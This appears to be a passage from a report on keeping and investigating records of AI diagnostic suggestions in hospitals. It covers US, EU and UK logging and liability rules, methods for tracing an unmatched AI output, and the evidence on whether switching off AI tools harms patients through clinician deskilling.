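### HIPAA and the record of access

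HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy and security of health information, requires hospitals and the companies that handle patient data for them to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data. This audit controls rule has applied to most of them since 2005, long before language models, and is meant to detect people who look at or change records without good reason.

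In the case, a log that meets this rule might show that a service account read the laboratory results at 14:05. This would be useful evidence that some program had access to the D-dimer result four minutes before the order. But the hospital could comply without recording anything else about the model call, and the rule does not cover why a model produced a particular output.

The rule does not list the events to record or set a retention period for the logs. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep the documentation that its security rules call for, such as policies and risk assessments, for six years. Whether that includes raw audit logs is open to interpretation, so a cautious hospital keeps them for six years too. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records, including the order, the scan report and any AI output saved in the chart, for at least five years.

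HIPAA also applies to MedLog records, because the prompts in them contain patient data. A hospital that adopts MedLog therefore has to record who reads those records.

State laws add duties to tell patients when AI is used, but they do little to preserve a record of where a recommendation came from. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and disclose its use to the patient. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when AI is part of a patient's care. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Under these laws, the patient in the case might learn that the hospital used an AI assistant, but she would not learn which assistant or version it was, or what it had read about her.

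### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring the missing record. It divides its main duties for high-risk systems between the provider (here, the vendor that supplies the system) and the deployer (the hospital that uses it). EU device law requires an outside body to check most software that informs diagnosis, and the AI Act treats AI that needs such a check as high-risk.

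Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to contain events relevant to three purposes:

- finding situations in which the system may become dangerous or has undergone a substantial change;
- helping the vendor monitor the product after it goes on sale;
- helping the hospital monitor it in use.

Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain to serve these purposes. A vendor might argue that the time, the version and the final suggestion are enough, while a hospital might want the full prompt and every retrieved passage. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Logs for these systems must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A hospital would benefit from the same four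 facts about a suggested diagnosis, but the law doesn't require diagnostic systems to log them.

Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of hospitals. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

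The phrase "under their control" could leave the evidence split between the vendor and the hospital. If the assistant runs on the vendor's server, the vendor has the log of the model call, and the hospital has the log of the screen and the doctor's click. Each must keep its own log, but neither article requires a shared identifier to connect them. The hospital should ask for one in the contract.

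Six months would be long enough for the colleague who asks after three weeks, but too short for a fault that lasts for years, as Practice Fusion's did. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, including descriptions of the training data and changes to the system. But that documentation describes the product in general and is mainly for regulators.

A vendor often gets its language model from another company. The AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. A good agreement would require the model company to announce every version change.

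A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool becomes the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker normally has to cooperate with the hospital and hand over documentation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), however, the maker doesn't have to do either if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital responsible for a model whose origins it has no right to learn.

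Patients gain little directly from these provisions. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems on its list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage of patients but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### The postponement to 2028

The same regulation, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, postponed the three articles on logs without changing them. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned, and from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses. The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

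An assistant that triages emergency patients and also counts as a medical device belongs to both groups. The new text sets a date for each group but none for a system in both, so a careful vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than each individual copy, so a vendor that sells one copy of its assistant in July 2028 can go on selling the same design afterwards without adding logs. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this may include systems for some public hospitals.

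Whether a language model stays exempt from logging depends largely on what counts as a significant change. New weights that reorder the likely diagnoses would seem to qualify. A small edit to the hidden instructions might not, although it can have the same effect. A regulator needs a version history to apply the test, so the exemption is safest for a vendor that keeps good records other than logs.

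### The overlap with EU device law

Makers of medical devices already have to manage risks, document their designs and monitor products after sale. They objected to doing similar work twice, and the 2026 regulation contains a mechanism to prevent this. It works in three steps:

1. The European Commission compares a duty in the AI Act with the duties in device law.
2. If device law gives equal or better protection, the Commission may limit the AI Act's duty for specified systems, provided that overall protection does not fall.
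3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

The Commission has to adopt these measures by 2 August 2027. The mechanism covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could affect the design of logs under Article 12 and the vendor's duty to keep them under Article 19, but not the hospital's duty to keep logs under Article 26. In theory, a hospital could then have to keep logs that the system no longer had to generate. This shouldn't happen if the Commission applies its own test strictly, because device law has no equivalent general rule on automatic event logs. Risk management is a much better candidate for these measures, since both laws cover it in detail.

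A pending revision of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would move medical devices from the first to the second of the AI Act's two lists of product laws. The Act applies in full to products on the first list. Only a few of its articles apply to products on the second, and the law for each product has to supply any other requirements for AI. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would therefore no longer apply directly to medical devices. Instead, the Commission would update the requirements in device law to take account of the AI Act, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains.

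It is unclear how many of these requirements would still apply after the move. Team-NB, which represents bodies that certify devices, argues in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the choice of list would not change what developers have to do, because device law would absorb the same requirements. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both groups have an interest in the result because their members earn money from such checks.

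The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the second list and ordered the Commission to carry specific parts of the AI Act into machinery law. These parts include the design of logs and the vendor's duty to keep them, but not Article 26, the source of the hospital's duty to keep its own logs. If medical devices are treated the same way, Team-NB would be right about vendors, but the hospital's duty would disappear.

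During the negotiations on the 2026 regulation, Parliament wanted to put AI requirements for medical technology entirely in device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both laws in parallel and prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The revision reopens this disagreement, and Parliament's health committee has since approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports.

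The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). In its progress report, the Council of the EU had expected the vote in early 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text, so a vendor designing its logs today can't know which law will govern them in August 2028, though it can be fairly sure it will need them.

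### When a vendor withholds the evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives vendors another reason to keep records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law.

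Suppose the dye in the CT scan had damaged the patient's kidneys. She sues the vendor in an EU country, arguing that the assistant was defective because it hid a likely alternative and steered the doctor towards an unnecessary scan. She has the chart, the negative scan and her kidney results, but nothing about how the assistant works.

Ordinarily she would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps her by letting the court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the raw list with pneumonia at 39%, if her own evidence makes the claim plausible. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a million lines of raw log might not be enough.

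If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The vendor can try to rebut that presumption, and the patient still has to show that the defect caused her injury. Proving causation could be difficult here, because many doctors would have ordered the scan without any suggestion from software.

The presumption covers only evidence that the vendor has and withholds, so it could favor a vendor that never logged the call. The directive partly closes this gap by having courts also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation as the law requires.

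That example will have little effect on medical AI before August 2028, because the AI Act doesn't require most of these products to keep logs until then. A patient injured in 2027 by an AI assistant without logs would have to rely on another provision, which lets a court presume a defect or its causal link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. An untraceable recommendation from a large language model seems a strong case for this presumption, though national courts have not yet applied the provision.

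Logs under the AI Act may be kept for only six months, far less than the time a patient has to sue under the liability law. She has three years from when she learns of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, and the manufacturer's liability generally lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the injury is slow to appear. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but lose its best defence under the liability law, because a log can also prove that the assistant worked properly.

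The directive is about manufacturers, so it does not make a hospital liable for a doctor's mistake. It also does not let the court order a hospital that isn't a party to the case to disclose evidence, although national law may. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence too, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. If the screen log is on the hospital's server, the patient may have to seek it under data protection law or in a separate claim for negligence.

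### The United Kingdom

The UK has no logging rule like Article 12. Software with a medical purpose can be a medical device under regulations from 2002, and since June 2025 manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale. In England, two NHS safety standards require both the vendor and the organization that installs the software to keep a hazard log and a written safety case. A hazard log lists what could go wrong, such as a screen that leaves out an alternative diagnosis, and what people have done to prevent it. Reviewers can check it for known faults, but it contains nothing about individual patients. The NHS generally keeps adult hospital records for eight years, so a reviewer in England would find the order and the scan report, but would find a record of the model call only if the hospital had chosen to store it.

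### The case under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the links in the pulmonary embolism case. It assumes the assistant is a medical device, except in the rows on the FDA's review criterion and source attributes. None of the rules expressly requires anyone to keep the display, the exact screen Dr A saw at 14:05. The AI Act's logs might include it, depending on how vendors and regulators interpret Article 12. The duties to report or withdraw a dangerous product are separate.

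| Rule | Link covered | Who is responsible | For how long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review criterion | Guideline, patient data and a description of the training data; to show, not to keep | Vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation | No period | Current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 |
| FDA quality rules | Model version | Vendor | Expected life of the device, and at least two years after release | In force |
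| HTI-1 source attributes | Description of the training data; release and revision dates | Vendor of certified record software | While it supplies the tool | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 |
| HIPAA audit controls | Access to patient data | Hospital, and companies that handle its data | No period for logs; six years for required documentation | 2005 |
| Medicare record rules | Patient data and the clinician's act, as they stand in the chart | Hospital | At least five years | In force |
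| Texas and California laws | None; the patient learns that AI played a part | Clinician or health facility | No period for AI records | 2025, with a further Texas law from January 2026 |
| EU device law | Model version, in technical documentation | Vendor | Ten years after the last unit goes on the market | In force |
| EU AI Act: logs | Model call, in detail that the Act leaves open | Vendor and hospital, each for the logs it controls | At least six months | 2 August 2028; 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage |
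| EU AI Act: documentation | Training data and model version, in general terms | Vendor | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Same dates as the logs |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None to keep; any relevant evidence the vendor has, if a court orders it | Vendor | Liability generally lasts ten years, or up to 25 for slow injuries | Products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |
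| UK rules | Known hazards; the clinician's act, in the chart | Vendor and hospital for hazards; hospital for the chart | Generally eight years for adult hospital records | In force |

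## How to investigate a recommendation with no recorded origin

Even a hospital that logs more than the law requires will sometimes have gaps in its records. Suppose the hospital in the pulmonary embolism case uses MedLog. The patient's chart contains the line "Possible pulmonary embolism. Consider CT angiogram", stored at 14:05 with the AIAST label. Three weeks later, the colleague searches the log for the model call that produced this line and finds no match.

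### Preserving the evidence

The hospital should copy any remaining evidence before anyone restarts, updates or switches off the assistant. The missing record may be recoverable. Noori and colleagues included write-behind caching in MedLog, which lets software hold new records in a temporary store and write them to the permanent log later. A restart could erase the record if it is still in the temporary store.

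The hospital needs copies of:

- the MedLog records, the audit log and the gateway's records for several days on either side of the suggestion;
- the vendor's own logs of model calls;
- anything still waiting in a cache or queue;
- the assistant's current version, instructions, thresholds, guideline library and account permissions;
- the chart entry, with its metadata and edit history;
- any backups from that period that are due for deletion.

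The hospital should ask the vendor in writing, on the same day, to suspend log deletion, because the vendor may delete its logs on a schedule the hospital doesn't know. The current settings are worth copying even though the suggestion is three weeks old, because an investigator with a dated list of changes can work back from them to the settings in use when the suggestion was made.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, which uses an AI tool for prostate scans as its example, similarly advises radiology teams to keep the scans and the AI's outputs after a serious incident and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. A quick fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Whether to stop the tool is a separate decision, and preserving evidence is no reason to leave a dangerous tool running.

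Investigators can use old copies to settle a question when every log has failed. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. The alert had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Staff were supposed to document every rule edit by hand, but their database listed no change to this rule since 2006. The researchers then found a little-known automatic log of edits, but because of a software fault in it, they could not reconstruct the order and dates of the changes.

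Backup tapes finally revealed the cause. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's gender and one on smoking, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert never fired. The researchers could not find out why the conditions were added, though an analyst may have opened the wrong rule.

Commercial software can have the same weakness. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reports that edits to alerts at Oregon Health & Science University overwrote the earlier versions. The vendor offered a way to keep them, but the hospital had not been using it.

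### Counting the suggestions without a match

The unmatched suggestion may be an isolated slip or part of a larger fault. To find out, the hospital can list every suggestion with the AIAST label from the past few months, search the log for each one's identifier, and plot the number of unmatched suggestions per day.

A control chart helps to separate an unusual day from ordinary variation. If the average daily count is *c*, the usual upper limit is

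*c* + 3√*c*

With an average of two unmatched suggestions a day, the limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2, so seven in one day would be a reason to check what happened that day. A sudden and lasting rise suggests a change to the software, while a short spike suggests an outage. A small, steady number is more likely to come from a routine practice, such as copying text between notes.

Wright and his colleagues used daily alert counts to estimate the size of four malfunctions at the Boston hospital. They fitted a line to the counts from normal days, allowing for weekends and long-term growth, and projected it through the malfunction. For the thyroid alert in the table, the line predicted 33,293 alerts and the system produced 23,519, so 9,774 were missing.

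| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | The researchers graphed all 201 active alerts |
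| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart disease | An outside service that classifies drugs failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

These figures count alerts, not patients, because the same alert can fire many times for one person.

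The thyroid fault was hard to see even on a graph. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, and the alert applied only after a year on the drug. The number of alerts therefore stayed normal for the first year and then fell slowly. An investigator who looked only for changes made on the day the graph began to fall would have missed the cause, which occurred a year earlier.

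Users complained about extra alerts but not about missing ones. During the upgrade fault, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, which any doctor would notice. Nobody has a reason to call the help desk when an alert doesn't appear, or when a log record is missing, since the doctor's screen looks the same without the record.

Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software in hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 19 had them at least once a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the sites. None of the officers was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The officers volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate, but its results make it unlikely that the Boston hospital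 was an exception.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected 68 cases from 14 US sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and reviews of alert counts had found 17. Users probably notice a smaller share than this, because many cases came from interviews, and staff can only describe faults they know about. In one case, an outside service's advice on ordering scans failed to reach the health record for four days. Nobody complained, and the hospital noticed only because automatic monitoring flagged a drop from over 1,000 alerts a day to none.

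In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues examined five years of counts for 226 alerts and found 21 with suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions that no user or analyst had noticed, eight had harmless explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine. Control charts caught 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts they could be applied to, but also flagged 44 that had looked normal to the researcher.

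A sudden rise can also have a cause outside the software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. The frequency of an alert about isolating infectious patients had risen sharply in April 2023, although technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about the same time. In the pulmonary embolism case, a jump in unmatched suggestions might coincide with a new ward opening or a change in how doctors write notes.

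Nearly all of this evidence comes from alerts with fixed rules. BEACON's fault with old lactate results in Bern suggests that AI errors can be just as hard to notice.

### Sorting the possible causes

Six explanations could account for the missing model call. Each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Logging failure | The gateway or the model host has a call for this patient at about 14:05 | Complete records from the model host, with no such call |
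| Unrecorded update | The assistant's files or instructions changed shortly before the unmatched suggestions began | Identical hashes before and after that date |
| Another tool writing through the same account | The audit log places the writing program on another tool's server | Only the assistant can use the account, and the line came from its server |
| Text copied from an older note | An earlier entry has the same words and does have a model call | No earlier entry with these words in any chart the writer had opened |
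| A person's entry mislabelled as AI | A user typed the line, perhaps into a template that adds the AIAST label | The edit history shows that a program wrote the line |
| Unauthorized access | A login from an unknown device, or one that the account's owner doesn't recognize | Every relevant login belongs to a known person and device, in a log that an intruder could not have edited |

An update can make the record of a call harder to find without deleting it. If the vendor changed the format of the identifiers that link the chart to the log, the colleague's search might miss the record because it still uses the old format. The thyroid alert failed in much the same way when the drug's code changed. Searching the log by patient and time instead of by identifier would show whether the record is there.

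Copying is plausible because the patient had a knee operation three weeks before she came to the emergency department. An assistant could have suggested pulmonary embolism during that hospital stay, and somebody could have pasted the old note into the new one. The model call would then be in the log under the earlier date.

Ordinary maintenance is the most likely cause. In the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues, the most common causes were errors in building a rule (14 cases), errors in designing it (11), new codes that nobody added to the rule (10) and software defects (10). None of the ten categories was unauthorized access, although a study based on asking staff about malfunctions is unlikely to uncover intrusions. The security team should still check for an intrusion on the first day, because the intruder may continue to have access.

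The investigator should also talk to Dr A early, because she may remember typing or pasting the line. The Boston researchers found that users often knew about malfunctions when software developers and safety leaders did not. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The team traced the root causes mainly through clinician feedback and chart reviews.

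A technical failure often has an organizational cause. In Oregon, a flu vaccination reminder failed to appear in two winters because the analyst who had to switch it on by hand each year was on leave both times. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) suggests adapting the revised London Protocol, a method for investigating clinical incidents, to cases that involve AI. Investigators using the protocol treat an incident as a "window on the system" and examine how people, technology and the organization affected one another. They would ask why nobody noticed the missing records for three weeks, as well as which program failed to write them.

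### Replaying the case

If the model host has a record of the call, the hospital can recover much of what it needs from that record. If several explanations remain, the hospital can rerun the stored version of the assistant on the patient's data as they stood at 14:05. It should do this on a separate copy of the software so that the replay can't add anything to the live chart.

The investigator should first replay suggestions whose records are complete. If the replay reproduces 45 of 50, the method works about 90% of the time when the origin is known. If it reproduces only 20, a failure to reproduce the unmatched suggestion would mean very little.

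A match shows that a version could have produced the suggestion, but not that it did, because another version might have given the same answer. Suppose the hospital suspects either version 4.2 of the assistant or the older version 4.1, which one department may still be using, and runs each 100 times.

| Result | Version 4.2 | Version 4.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism comes first | 93 | 90 | 1.03 |
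| The wording is exactly the same as in the chart | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The diagnosis barely helps tell the versions apart, since both nearly always suggest a clot for a patient like this. The exact wording is 40 times as likely from version 4.2 as from the other version, which is strong evidence for 4.2 over the other. But a person could still have copied the sentence from one of the assistant's earlier suggestions. In Curcin's terms, the hospital would have replicated the result without restoring its traceability.

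A single mismatch is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the assistant were as inconsistent as the San Diego model was on infections, about one replay in seven would fail to match even with the right version and data.

A hundred mismatches are far more informative. If a version suggested pulmonary embolism in only 3% of runs, the chance of never seeing it in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 100 mismatches, the investigator could be fairly confident that this version, given these inputs, was not the source. But the inputs may be wrong, because without a log record the investigator has to reconstruct them from the chart. Rerunning the version with one input changed at a time, such as the D-dimer result or the retrieved guideline passages, would show whether a plausible error in the reconstruction explains the mismatches.

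A simple risk score should match exactly, apart from rounding, so any larger difference means that the version or the data must be wrong.

### Finding every patient affected

Once the hospital has identified a faulty configuration, it has to find the other patients who received suggestions from it. HL7's guide describes a search that works like this:

1. Find the Device resource that represents the faulty configuration.
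2. Find every Provenance resource that lists this Device as an agent.
3. Follow each Provenance resource to its target, the piece of data that the AI created or changed.
4. Add any data that refer to the Device directly, without a Provenance resource. HL7's January version gives the examples of an observation's device field and a document's author field.
5. List the patients to whom all these data belong, and remove duplicates.

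If the fault lies in a prompt or a source document, the search instead finds every Provenance resource that lists that document as an input, then follows the targets in the same way. HL7 stresses that neither search is a judgment on the data. A suggestion from a faulty version may be sound, so someone still has to review it.

Both searches would miss the suggestion that started the investigation if it has no Provenance resource. HL7 warns that an empty result does not mean AI was uninvolved. The hospital therefore also needs to find everything with the AIAST label from the relevant period and exclude whatever has a Provenance resource, which leaves the AI output of unknown origin.

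Suppose the assistant makes 480 suggestions a day, two of them without Provenance, and the faulty configuration was in use throughout the hospital for 20 days. The search by Device finds 9,560 suggestions, and the search for labels without Provenance adds 40, so the hospital has 9,600 to review.

Other data may depend on these suggestions. For example, an assistant might have read "possible pulmonary embolism" in the chart and used it to write a discharge summary. To find such data, the hospital can search for Provenance resources that list any of the 9,600 suggestions as an input, add their targets to the list, and repeat until it finds nothing new. This search would miss text that a person copied without its label, but searching the notes for the exact wording might find some of it.

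None of these searches can find a patient for whom the assistant should have suggested something but didn't. This is a serious gap, because the same kind of error can cause both false and missing suggestions. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how alerts handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

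To find missed patients, the hospital has to search by clinical details. For the lead alert, that would mean listing children aged 23 to 29 months who had no lead result from the previous six months. For pulmonary embolism, it might mean listing patients with a high D-dimer and a recent operation who had no scan. The hospital could also run a corrected version of the tool on old charts and compare its suggestions with the originals. This takes more work but can catch patients who don't fit an obvious pattern.

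### When the search fails

Some investigations end without an answer. Kassakian and colleagues could not explain nine of their suspicious cases (43%), even after searching the change records and interviewing analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff. They compared the work to looking for a needle dropped in a haystack up to five years earlier, and thought it would have been much easier closer to the time.

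A doctor can still judge from the patient's findings whether a scan was reasonable, and a missing origin is not evidence that the advice was wrong. The negative result doesn't prove the advice was wrong either, because doctors order such scans to find out whether there is a clot.

The hospital still can't check how the suggestion arose, including whether the software read the right patient's results or whether the screen left out another likely diagnosis. It also can't narrow down which other suggestions the fault may have affected. When it knew the configuration, it had 9,600 suggestions to review. Without that information, it might start with the 180 unmatched suggestions from the past 90 days, but whatever produced them could also have affected any of the 43,200 suggestions made in that time.

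The final report should list the causes the hospital ruled out, those that remain possible, and the evidence that would have distinguished between them. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that reports of AI incidents include the product version, the state of the input, the output, the user's response and, where possible, how many times people used the system. In this case, the report should list the version and input as "unknown", because a plausible guess could lead a later investigator to look for the wrong fault. The number of uses matters because two unmatched suggestions out of five would suggest a much more frequent problem than two out of 480.

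If unmatched suggestions keep appearing, the hospital has another chance to find the cause. While the assistant remains in use, the hospital can record every call in full at the gateway, give each program its own account, and check hourly for new unmatched suggestions. It would then find the next one within about an hour rather than after three weeks, and the caches and vendor logs would probably still be intact.

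## When stopping a system protects patients and when it harms them

While the hospital investigates why it can't trace some of the assistant's suggestions, it has to decide whether doctors should keep seeing them. A wrong suggestion can lead to a needless scan or the wrong drug. But if the hospital switches the assistant off, doctors may miss a diagnosis that it would have suggested.

### Comparing the expected harms

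Suppose a large hospital's assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a day. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- 2% of the recommendations, or 20 a day, are untraceable.
- 10% of the untraceable ones, or 2 a day, are wrong.
- Doctors act on 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 0.6 wrong actions a day.
- The assistant catches 3 diagnoses a day that doctors would otherwise miss.

Assume for now that the 980 traceable recommendations contain no errors, that the caught diagnoses are spread evenly across all 1,000, and that a wrong action does as much harm as a missed diagnosis. If the hospital keeps using the assistant unchanged, it catches 3 diagnoses a day that would otherwise be missed and causes 0.6 wrong actions, for a net benefit of 2.4. If it stops the assistant, the net benefit is zero. If it withholds only the 20 untraceable recommendations, it avoids all the wrong actions and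 loses just 2% of the caught diagnoses, for a net benefit of 2.94.

Withholding untraceable recommendations works only if software can detect them before a doctor sees them. The software could check each recommendation for a log record and a Provenance resource, and withhold any that lacks either. This check would still miss a complete but false record, such as one that lists version 4.2 when version 4.1 was running.

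The answer changes if a wider fault caused the missing origins. For example, an update that broke the log might also have broken the link to the laboratory, making 10% of all recommendations wrong. Doctors would then act on 30 wrong recommendations a day. The table shows the number of diagnoses caught minus the number of wrong actions per day.

| Option | Errors only in the untraceable 2% | 10% of all recommendations wrong |
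|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 3 − 0.6 = **2.4** | 3 − 30 = **−27** |
| Withhold the untraceable 2% | 2.94 − 0 = **2.94** | 2.94 − 29.4 = **−26.46** |
| Stop | **0** | **0** |

The break-even point is the overall error rate *e* at which wrong actions equal catches:

1,000 × *e* × 0.3 = 3, so *e* = 1%

Above 1%, the hospital does better to stop.

At first the hospital won't know which column applies. If *p* is the probability that the whole system is faulty, the expected result of withholding is 2.94 × (1 − *p*) − 26.46 × *p*, which reaches zero when *p* is 10%. With these numbers, a 10% chance of such a fault is enough to justify stopping the system.

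Doctors can reduce that suspicion quickly by reviewing a random sample of traceable recommendations. If 10% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 30 would be only 4% (0.9³⁰). Ruling out an error rate of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 recommendations with no errors. At ten minutes per recommendation, the small sample would take 5 hours of doctors' time and the large one 50, so the hospital could rule out a severe general fault in a morning, but not a mild one.

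### What the sum leaves out

A wrong action and a missed diagnosis rarely do equal harm. A needless CT angiogram exposes the patient to radiation and dye, while a missed pulmonary embolism can kill her. If a wrong action is a fifth as harmful as a missed diagnosis, the break-even error rate rises from 1% to 5%. For an assistant that suggests drug doses, a wrong action might be five times as harmful as a missed suggestion, and the break-even rate would fall to 0.2%.

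Errors can also be correlated. An average of 0.6 wrong actions a day is 18 a month, and one bad file in the guideline library could cause all 18 in patients with kidney disease, or in a single weekend. A second opinion protects less against such an error if the second doctor has read the same suggestion.

The figure of 3 catches a day also depends on how well doctors work without the assistant. If the hospital measured that before introducing the assistant, the figure may be out of date, because doctors may have come to rely on it.

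### Doctors who have grown used to AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

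In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%.

A hospital that switched the AI off under these conditions would find adenomas in 29 fewer patients per 1,000 than if it left the AI on, and in 60 fewer than before it had the AI. If it had expected to return to its earlier performance, it would have underestimated how much stopping would harm patients.

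There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

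Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish team had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while taking the camera out. This is a serious gap because hurried doctors find fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that chance may also have contributed, since rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous.

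Whether the doctor has lost a skill or a habit makes little difference to a patient examined the day after a system is stopped. The distinction matters more for planning, because a habit is probably quicker to restore.

A Norwegian trial is closer to a planned stop, because the doctors stopped using the AI completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

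| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It covers a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, during which detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors also gain experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss. Growing experience could also have hidden a loss in their own trial.

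The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

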